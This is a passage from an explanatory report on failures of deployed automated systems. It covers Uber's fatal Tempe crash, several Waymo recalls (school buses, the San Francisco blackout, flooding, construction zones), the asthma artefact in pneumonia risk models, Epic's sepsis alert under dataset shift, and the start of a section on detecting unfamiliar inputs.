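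A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that the prediction errors mattered more than the delay. Within Uber's braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph. It was still about 50 metres away when the software first labelled the woman a bicycle, so a correct prediction then would have let it stop in time. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was only about 22 metres away. If it had started braking immediately, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because the limits allowed braking to build up only slowly. Uber later quadrupled the limit on how fast braking could build up, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

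The operator was the remaining safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down from about six seconds until one second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one in the autumn of 2017. It had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the pedestrian's movement, assuming that its braking system's sensors worked perfectly. The system avoided her in 17 simulations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

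When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its software kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, and it treated crossing the road as a possible goal for any pedestrian. Uber had removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. It also kept the Volvo system on, put two people in each car and limited the speed to 25 mph. In Uber's own simulation, the new software identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash.

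### A school bus and a rule against blocking it

Waymo runs driverless taxis. In autumn 2025 some of them drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Drivers in the United States generally have to wait while such a bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, a hinged sign on its side. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, describes the case that prompted the agency's first investigation of these incidents. A Waymo car in Atlanta approached a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued along the other side past the stop arm.

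Waymo explained the fault in a recall filing to the regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included features that stop a car from holding up priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and the older features then made the car drive on.

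The cars in these cases recognised the bus, since they slowed or stopped for it, and keeping out of a bus's way is a sensible rule. The design in effect assumed that a car waiting correctly for a school bus would not count as blocking it, which was true until the prediction method changed. Someone who tested the new predictions only for accuracy might have missed the problem, because a small change in a prediction can have a large effect when another rule depends on it.

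NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reported that officials in Austin documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses in the school year that began in 2025. In one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Atlanta's schools reported six cases. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the fault, but 25 passes are too few to establish how dangerous it was. If each pass had the same chance of a collision, 25 passes without one would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of up to about 11% per pass. The real chance was probably much lower, since Waymo states that the sensors for detecting pedestrians were working normally, but it can't be estimated precisely from so few passes.

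Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while examining a rise in such incidents. Between 5 and 17 November they updated all the affected cars to prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of another vehicle's way. On 2 December the company's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses and decided to formally recall 3,067 driving systems. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told the broadcaster KSAT that the update had raised performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area" (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025).

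Waymo's explanation may not cover every incident. Its filing attributes the fault solely to the August release, but *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) reports that the six Atlanta cases went back to May. The newspaper doesn't date them all, but any that happened before the release must have had another cause. According to The Robot Report, the Austin school district counted five violations after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off hours. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, then asked the company whether it had done so or planned to.

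### The query into whether the school-bus remedy worked

On 12 January 2026, two months after the update, a Waymo car with no passengers was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to Waymo's remote assistance staff, who advise cars in unclear situations. A staff member in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, which supports Waymo's point that human drivers often break this law.

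If the update only changed the order of priority between two rules, it could not have prevented this incident, because the car did stop and then followed a person's wrong answer. The reject option works only if the person answers correctly, and a remote worker may see the scene less clearly than someone at the roadside. The software must have been uncertain enough to send a query, yet it accepted a one-word reply while the bus's lights were flashing in front of the car. A more cautious design could require a second opinion before a car passes anything that might be a school bus with children nearby.

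In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a completed recall fixed the fault. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported that the remedy was fully in place. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that quotes the regulator's filing, dates the opening to 6 November. It quotes NHTSA as reporting "a large number of reported incidents", "a majority" of which came after 17 November 2025. The total is not public. The regulator will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

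The remedy could have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update was complete, while the period after it included most of a school year. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those first two months and 25 in the next seven months of school. Most would have come after the remedy, but the monthly rate would have fallen by almost two-thirds. The number of miles driven near schools and the effort that districts put into reporting could also have changed. Without the dates of the incidents and the amount of driving, outsiders can't tell whether the rate rose or fell, although it did not fall to zero.

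Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is some evidence of progress, but weaker than it sounds, because a citation depends on someone recording the incident and the authorities deciding to issue one, and schools were closed for part of that time. According to the filing for the original recall, Waymo's own monitoring found the first event that the company connected with the fault, and that event led to no citation. The number of incidents per thousand encounters with stopped school buses would be much more informative, and Waymo probably has most of the data needed to calculate it.

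### The San Francisco blackout

In December 2025 a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity and switched off traffic lights across the city. As programmed, Waymo's cars treated a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and the vehicles take turns, and they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff that it was safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage.

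The requests for confirmation came in faster than the staff could answer them. Some cars waited for a reply and added to the congestion on already overloaded streets. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Waymo mentions no injuries in its account. The main danger was that a stationary car could delay an ambulance or a fire engine, at a time when city officials were asking residents to stay at home to leave room for emergency vehicles.

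This could happen without any single car making a mistake. As an invented example, suppose 30 people can each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 60. On an ordinary day, cars send 20 requests a minute and each gets an almost immediate answer. If a blackout raises the number to 100 a minute, the queue grows by 40 every minute. After half an hour, 1,200 requests are waiting, and a new one would take 20 minutes to reach the front. Testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the problem, because the delay comes from the number of cars that need help at the same time.

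Waymo said that it had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its service was small, and that they had worked in earlier, smaller outages. The approach relied on requests being spread out, as they are when cars run into unrelated difficulties, but a blackout gives hundreds of cars the same difficulty at once.

Afterwards, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. The first change should reduce the number of requests to staff by removing some of the human checks. Whether that makes the cars safer depends on how often those checks had caught mistakes, which Waymo didn't publish. Hiring more staff for rare emergencies would keep the checks, but Waymo would be paying people who usually have little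 to do.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to the company's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and drove on. The water was too deep. Entering such water can make a car lose control, which could have injured passengers if there had been any.

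The filing doesn't explain why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it. Slowing down would be reasonable for a shallow puddle, and stopping suddenly on a fast road could cause a rear-end collision. The choice depends on the probability of deep water and the harm each mistake would cause. Suppose stopping for a harmless puddle causes 1 unit of harm on average and driving into deep water causes 500. The car should then stop whenever the probability of deep water is above about 1 in 500. When the probability is that low, the car would usually be stopping for a puddle, and a developer who mostly hears complaints about needless stops may be tempted to set the threshold higher.

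Waymo restricted its service on the same day and decided on a recall four days later. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems, with software going back to March 2022. The school-bus fault came from one release and lasted about three months, whereas the flood recall applied to every system Waymo had in driverless use. This suggests that Waymo's cars had never had an adequate response to deep water on fast roads, so comparing the software with older versions would not have exposed the gap.

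As an immediate remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain, using weather information and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall, and NHTSA asked the company to describe one. These restrictions depend on someone predicting where the water will be. They should work reasonably well for a forecast storm on a road known to flood, but a burst water main could produce the same hazard without any warning in the forecast.

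### Construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area

Six Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. The cars did not recognise that the ramps were closed. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes the construction zones as "pre-planned". Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received and responded to information about closures.

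A month later, on 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that separated them from a closed lane and entered an area of active construction. According to Waymo's filing, the software may have put too much weight on avoiding another hazard on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The cause may differ between cars. If a car swerved through a gap in the cones to avoid another vehicle, for instance, it could have recognised the cones and still treated the closed lane as safer.

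Seven cars did this on one day, which is characteristic of automated fleets. Human drivers also drive into construction zones, but one driver's distraction doesn't make the next driver more distracted. Cars with the same software are likely to respond alike to the same arrangement of cones. The first car's mistake is therefore a strong warning about the next, which is useful if the company can detect the mistake and change something within hours.

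The filing mentions no injuries but states that driving at speed in a construction zone increases the chance of a collision. Road workers have little protection from a car that drives through the cones. Waymo again restricted freeway driving on 19 May, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 driving systems. Freeway service resumed on 25 June. By 29 June every affected car had software that was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one.

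The remedy also made more remote assistance available to cars that enter a construction zone. This can reduce the risk in an individual zone while making the fleet more dependent on a service that has already failed in two ways. In Austin a remote worker gave a wrong answer about a school bus, and in San Francisco the remote staff could not keep up. A major freeway closure could bring many requests at once, as the blackout did, so Waymo would need to test construction zones and a surge in requests together.

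### Recognising a hazard and responding to it

The Phoenix closures are the clearest failure of recognition among these cases. The cars did not recognise the signs and drove on as if the ramps were open. The cars in the school-bus cases and the car at the flood detected the hazard but responded badly. During the blackout, the cars identified the dark signals and followed a cautious procedure, which caused problems when many cars used it at once.

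The Tempe crash was partly a failure of recognition. Uber's software never labelled the woman as a pedestrian, and the correct label might have led to a correct prediction. But the software had detected something in the road, and over four seconds its label for the object switched between vehicle, bicycle and "other". That uncertainty was a good reason for caution, and the car could have slowed down during those seconds without the correct label. Instead, the software was designed to discard the object's past positions when the label changed.

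A practical way to tell the two types of failure apart is to ask whether a safer response was available, given only the information the system had at the time. In Phoenix there may have been none, if the software missed every sign of the closure. At the flood, the car could have stopped or turned back. Tempe was a failure of both types by this test. The test is harder to apply to the Bay Area, because the answer depends on what each car had detected and what it was maneuvering to avoid.

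The flood can also be seen as a failure of recognition, because the car detected the water but not its depth, and a perfect depth measurement would have prevented the error. But the car did have a warning that the water might be impassable. Sensors will always leave some uncertainty, so designers have to choose how a car responds when a hazard is only possible. If they choose badly, better sensors will make such cases rarer without correcting the response.

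Different types of failure need different remedies. More photographs of closed ramps could help a model recognise the next one, but more photographs of stopped school buses would have done little for cars that had already identified the bus and were following another rule. An alarm for out-of-distribution inputs would also have had mixed results. School buses are ordinary traffic, so the alarm might not have gone off. In Tempe the software had already labelled the object "other", which amounted to such an alarm, and then treated it as stationary. In San Francisco the cars did send requests for help, but the extra requests overloaded the staff.

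Accuracy, the usual measure of a recognition model, does not show whether the car responds correctly to what the model identifies. Suppose a model correctly identifies 99.9% of school buses, and the car illegally passes 1% of those buses and every bus the model misses. About nine out of ten illegal passes would involve buses that the model identified correctly. Raising the model's accuracy to 99.99% would cut recognition errors by a factor of ten but prevent less than a tenth of the illegal passes. A developer who measured only recognition might wrongly conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

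### Unforeseeable, or only not provided for

Varshney and Alemzadeh's observation that harm often occurs in unexpected conditions fits these cases only loosely. People cross roads away from crosswalks every day. Uber trained its operators to watch for them, and several operators, including the one in the crash, told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians while the cars were driving themselves. Uber knew about the condition and relied on its operators to handle it. The NTSB therefore criticised Uber for failing to manage an anticipated risk from the known limits of its software.

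The general conditions in the Waymo cases were not new either, but the company lacked an adequate response to the particular form each one took. School buses were already on the list of priority vehicles. The cars had a procedure for dark traffic signals and had used it in smaller outages. In its filing, Waymo described the restrictions it introduced after the flood as "additional", which implies that it already had some for bad weather. Road authorities plan most freeway construction weeks ahead.

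Waymo could reasonably reply that this is easy to say afterwards. Almost any event can count as foreseeable or unforeseeable, depending on how broadly it is described. "Road works" would be on anyone's list of hazards, but "cones marking a closed lane beside a car that is avoiding something else" probably would not. A developer also faces thousands of foreseeable conditions and can't prepare equally well for all of them. The company described the San Francisco outage as an event of unusual magnitude, and the number of dark signals supports that description.

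The reply is most convincing for the school buses, where the hazard came from a combination of features. A system with 100 rules has 4,950 pairs of rules and 161,700 groups of three, each of which could behave badly in some situation, and no team can think through all of those by hand. But a team can catch a bad combination without foreseeing it. Waymo could have run the new software on recordings of earlier encounters with school buses and checked whether any car moved off too soon. Its filing doesn't specify what tests it ran before the August release, so it is unclear whether it ran this test and missed the fault or didn't run it.

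The reply is less convincing for the blackout. Nobody could have predicted the date of the power cut, but Waymo knew how many cars it had and how many people were available to answer them. It could have calculated how many simultaneous requests the staff could handle, then considered which events might produce more. Waymo said afterwards that it was adapting the procedure to its current scale. The fleet's growth, which was the part of the situation that Waymo controlled, had changed the operating conditions even though the streets were the same.

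Uber could have anticipated the danger to jaywalkers before the Tempe crash, because its own operators kept encountering them. Its crash record, however, looked reassuring. In the 18 months before the crash, its cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car, and no pedestrian was struck in any of the 37. An engineer who ranked hazards by that record would have worked on rear-end collisions first. The crash statistics left out the jaywalkers whom operators had met without an accident, although those encounters were the better guide to what the software could not do.

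## Hospital prediction models when patients and practice changed

Hospital records count a patient saved by prompt treatment as a survivor, much like a patient who was never in danger. Uber's crash record had a similar gap, since it omitted the jaywalkers its operators had avoided. A model trained on hospital records learns how patients fared under the care they received, so its predictions can become wrong if that care changes, even when the software stays the same.

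### Asthma as a sign of low risk

In the mid-1990s a US research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the most accurate models were neural networks, which are too complicated for a person to read. The neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs to get a score. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

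The project also tried a method that produces readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Outside hospital, their risk would have been much higher than average.

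An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. Researchers normally check a model's predictions on patients kept out of the training data. One of the project's datasets had 14,199 patients, 9,847 for training and 4,352 for testing. The asthmatics in the test group had presumably received the same intensive care as those in the training group, so a model would score better on the test by treating asthma as a good sign.

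### Why triage would have removed the cause of the pattern

The model estimated one probability, and a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs another:

$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma, usual care}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma, sent home})$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of asthmatics with pneumonia die under usual care and 20% would die at home. A hospital sends home anyone whose predicted risk is below 8%. The model correctly predicts a 5% risk for asthmatics, so the hospital sends them home without the intensive care that had kept their risk that low. Among 1,000 such patients, deaths rise from 50 to 200, even though the patients, the disease and the model's output have not changed.

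Retraining the model each year on the previous year's patients would not solve the problem. The death rate among asthmatics who were sent home would be 20%, so the retrained model would recommend admitting them again. Their death rate would then fall back to 5%, and the next version of the model would recommend sending them home.

Caruana (2022), in the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the same model good for health insurers but thinks it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many customers will die under usual care, and its forecast doesn't change that care.

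The asthma rule never decided a real patient's treatment. The researchers could have repaired the neural networks, for example by removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned a rule that would send them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, and could correct its asthma weight by hand.

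Repairs to the model can leave part of the error in place. Setting the asthma weight to zero gives a patient with asthma the same predicted risk as an otherwise similar patient without it, which is still too low if asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. If the researchers delete the feature and retrain, the model may learn part of the same effect from related features such as wheezing.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on the 14,199 patients and found the asthma pattern again. In their model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably for the same reason. The original project had not recognised these two patterns. The pneumonia model had only 56 terms to check, but a second model in the same paper, which predicted readmission to hospital, had more than 4,000, too many for experts to examine one by one.

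### The Epic sepsis alert before the pandemic

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell whether a patient has sepsis until it is advanced. Epic Systems, an American company that sells hospital record software, offers a model that computes a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the original version. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed that version on more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

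Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) independently tested Epic's sepsis model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using records of 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of them. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

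Much of the gap between the two AUC figures came from the labels. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases by billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, objected to Epic's definition of sepsis, though he did not call its analysis wrong. His group discarded scores that came after clinicians had acted, since an alert at that point is of little use.

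A model can score well on late predictions by picking up signs that clinicians already suspect the disease. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Kamran and colleagues in which the original model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than guessing, when only predictions made before treatment were counted.

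The Michigan test took place before COVID-19, so the pandemic can't explain its results. The hospital's patients and records may have differed from those Epic used, but the validation doesn't separate the effect of any such differences from the effect of the labels.

### Why Michigan switched the alert off

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were far too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. Between the third week before a hospital's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, as hospitals cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert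 rose from 9% to 21%.

Part of that increase comes from having fewer patients. If none of the missing patients would have caused an alert, 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would be 14%. The absence of healthier patients therefore explains at most about 45% of the rise in the share. The 410 extra alerts a day came from patients who were sicker or whose inputs to the model were different.

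Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* attributes the false alarms to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. In most winters, fever in a hospital patient is a reason to suspect a bacterial infection, but in April 2020 it was often a sign of COVID-19.

Wong, Cao and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so nobody knows how much less accurate the alerts became. They point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt a ward that is short of staff, and that hospitals had designed their response to sepsis mainly around bacterial infection. So an alert could correctly identify a patient who was getting worse and still prompt the wrong treatment. Michigan's decision was reasonable however accurate the alerts were, because the nurses could no longer respond to all of them.

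### Changes in patients, records and responses

The pandemic changed the patients within weeks, but such changes can also take years. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) reports how a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 performed on patients from 2017–2019. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, it would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms in the later period than in the earlier one. A doctor would hardly notice one extra missed case in 100 patients. The comparison doesn't separate changes in the patients from changes in records and treatment.

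A hospital's records can change even when its patients don't. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Suppose a hospital using a model trained on these data connects its bedside monitors to the record system, and a healthy rate of 75 is now recorded as 75 instead of 0. A normal heart rate is then an out-of-distribution input, and the prediction depends on how the model happens to behave in a range where it had no training data. New laboratory equipment or billing rules can have similar effects.

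Staff also change their behaviour in response to alerts. They may order antibiotics sooner, take more blood cultures, or stop reading alerts after too many false ones. The original Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a change in prescribing could alter the score directly.

The right fix depends on which of these changes has happened. Retraining on recent patients may help if the illness is new. If the meaning of a field in the record has changed, an engineer should first correct the field. If staff have begun to treat flagged patients earlier, retraining on the results could repeat the asthma mistake, since the model may learn that those patients were never in danger.

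### Why harm is slow to appear in the figures

To count the cases a model missed, a hospital has to know who had sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) counted a patient as a suspected infection only if staff had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. They acknowledge that this leaves out anyone with sepsis who never received treatment. A patient overlooked by both the model and the doctors therefore doesn't count as a miss, despite being the one who most needed the alert.

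Small hospitals also have to wait for enough cases to detect a decline in a model's performance. If the share of sepsis cases that a model catches drops from 60% to 50%, a hospital needs roughly 190 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop by the usual statistical standard. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, two small hospitals had 102 cases between them in five and a half months. At that rate, each would need about 20 months.

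Successful treatment distorts the figures further. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would suffer organ failure without prompt treatment, and doctors prevent it in 30 of those 40. The records then show 10 correct alerts and 90 false ones. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When the share of patients receiving the treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the measured share of cases caught was about 40% too low and the measured share of correct alerts was about 65% too low, even though the model predicted as well as before.

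Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient who doesn't have sepsis, those orders can help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, and the false alarm then counts as a correct prediction. Wong, Currey and colleagues mention this danger, but sepsis rates at their hospitals stayed about the same after the new model was introduced, which suggests the effect was small there.

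A hospital could withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients and compare the results, but Ansari and colleagues object that this may endanger patients once staff depend on the alert. The hospital could track deaths instead, but the results are hard to interpret because deaths also vary with the season and with other changes in care. Ansari and colleagues' method estimates what would have happened without the alert, but it requires knowing how well the treatment works. Also, no test can confirm that the estimate has accounted for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients.

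### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. The new version had a higher AUC than the original at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. When thresholds were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. These thresholds ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

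Dutta and colleagues ran the new version at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores, so alerts could not affect treatment. The table compares the results with Michigan's earlier ones, using thresholds for the new version that balance missed cases against false alarms.

| | Original model, Michigan | Revised model, all encounters | Revised model, patients admitted from the emergency department |
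|---|---|---|---|
| Share with sepsis | 7% | 2.9% | 10% |
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Sepsis cases caught | 33% | 82% | 69% |
| Patients flagged | 18% | 21% | 36% |
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 12% | 11% | 20% |

The overall AUC of 0.89 makes the model look better than it is, because about two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home, and most of them were easy to distinguish from sepsis patients. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who are more like Michigan's group, the AUC was 0.75. The two studies also defined sepsis differently. Three standard definitions applied to the same Massachusetts encounters gave 2,366, 3,881 and 5,832 cases.

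The new model depended less on clinicians' suspicions than the old one, but it may still depend on them to some extent. Leaving out predictions made after an order for antibiotics or cultures hardly changed its AUC, but leaving out those made after the first order for a lactate test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis, lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. The model's performance did not drift during the study, but the study lasted less than six months and did not include a pandemic or a new record system, so it is weak evidence that performance will remain stable.

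Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original model, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the revised model for live predictions.

### Monitoring and updates under medical-device rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now lets medical device manufacturers get future software changes approved in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will test them. This makes it easier to retrain a model when the patient population changes. But someone still has to notice changes in the hospital, like those in the pneumonia and COVID-19 cases, because the plan covers only changes the manufacturer makes to the software.

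*SMART* (2026), a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes a sample monitoring plan with a review every quarter and a new validation if the AUC drops below 0.72 or the frequency of the condition shifts by more than 10%. In spring 2020 the share of patients with sepsis alerts more than doubled within weeks, so a quarterly review might have come too late. The 10% limit could also cause false alarms. If it means a relative change, a hospital that expects 100 cases a quarter will exceed it by chance about 30% of the time. Effective treatment could push the measured AUC below 0.72 even when the model is working well.

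A hospital can count alerts per patient every day without waiting for diagnoses. The count can't show whether the alerts are correct, but it would have revealed the change in 2020 within a week or two. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in their *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, recommend a committee of people who know both the software and its clinical use, with a checklist and continuing monitoring. A daily count would let such a committee act before the diagnoses are complete. A model can also label unfamiliar patients "indeterminate" and leave them to a doctor, as Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*.

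Practice lags behind these proposals. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models had plans for surveillance after release. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), most clinical AI tools get no systematic re-evaluation once they are in use, and regulators rarely require it.

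### Whether to keep an imperfect alert

In the Michigan validation, the original Epic alert flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, including 183 in which staff had not treated the patient in time, or one in 38. If a nurse needs ten minutes to check a flagged patient and checks each patient once, finding one such case takes a little over six hours of work. That seems a good use of time if the check leads to earlier treatment. Dutta and colleagues cite research in which each hour of delay was associated with a 4% increase in mortality.

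The evidence on deaths is encouraging but weak. In a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues, the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced an alert based on the Epic model. Dutta and colleagues, who describe the study, warn that the hospital may have started to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a different alert, TREWS, within three hours than when they didn't. However, clinicians may have responded faster for patients who were easier to help.

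A hospital that switches off its alert also needs another way to find sepsis. In 2022, 65% of US hospitals used alerts based on a few simple signs of inflammation and 47% screened patients by hand, according to the CDC's *Sepsis Program Activities in Acute Care Hospitals*. Wong, Currey and colleagues consider the revised Epic model better than those simple signs. If staff have come to rely on an alert, removing it without a replacement could do more harm than its errors did.

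But the original model missed two-thirds of cases, and nurses who are reassured by the lack of an alert may watch those patients less closely. False alarms can also lead to unnecessary antibiotics. The six hours of work per useful alert are practical only when nurses have time to spare. In April 2020 they had more alerts to answer and more severely ill patients to look after, so each check took time from a patient who probably needed it more.

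Hospitals can also keep an alert but have it interrupt staff less often. Epic responded to the 2021 validation by recommending a higher alert threshold for doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cases. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces interruptions but doesn't make the first alert more likely to be right. The more than 100 organisations still using the original model would probably do better to move to the revised version, after running it on their own patients with alerts hidden from staff to set the threshold.

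## Experiments on whether a model can recognise unfamiliar inputs

A hospital model can refer an unfamiliar patient to a doctor, and a driverless car can stop in strange conditions, only if the system can detect that its input is unfamiliar. Most detectors estimate the model's epistemic uncertainty or the input's distance from the training data. They work well when new inputs look very different from the training data, and much less well when the two look similar.

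### Confidence, disagreement and distance

An image classifier gives each label on its list a probability. The simplest detector of unfamiliar inputs raises an alarm when the highest of these probabilities, the model's confidence, is low. Confidence may be low, with "dog" and "wolf" at 50% each, because the animal in the photograph really could be either or because the training data contained hardly any such animals.

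An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. Each starts from different random settings, so it learns a slightly different function. Training makes the networks agree on the training examples but not on other inputs, so disagreement on an input is evidence of missing knowledge. According to *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025), a good method should produce high epistemic uncertainty where examples are sparse, and high aleatoric uncertainty where examples are plentiful but their labels conflict.

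A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each of its weights (adjustable numbers) instead of a single value. To make a prediction, it draws many sets of weights and compares the answers. Developers of large networks have to approximate the distribution. Variational inference fits a simple distribution to the weights, while dropout switches off a random part of the network for each prediction.

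Distance methods compare the input with the training examples. A nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the closest examples, usually measured on features the network extracts from the image. A Mahalanobis score is the distance to the average example of a class, adjusted for how much the examples vary in each direction. Density methods use a generative model, which can produce new images like those in the training data, and calculate how probable an image is under that model.

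### Splitting entropy into two parts

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. For an ensemble of *M* members, where member *m* gives the probabilities *p<sub>m</sub>*, the usual decomposition is

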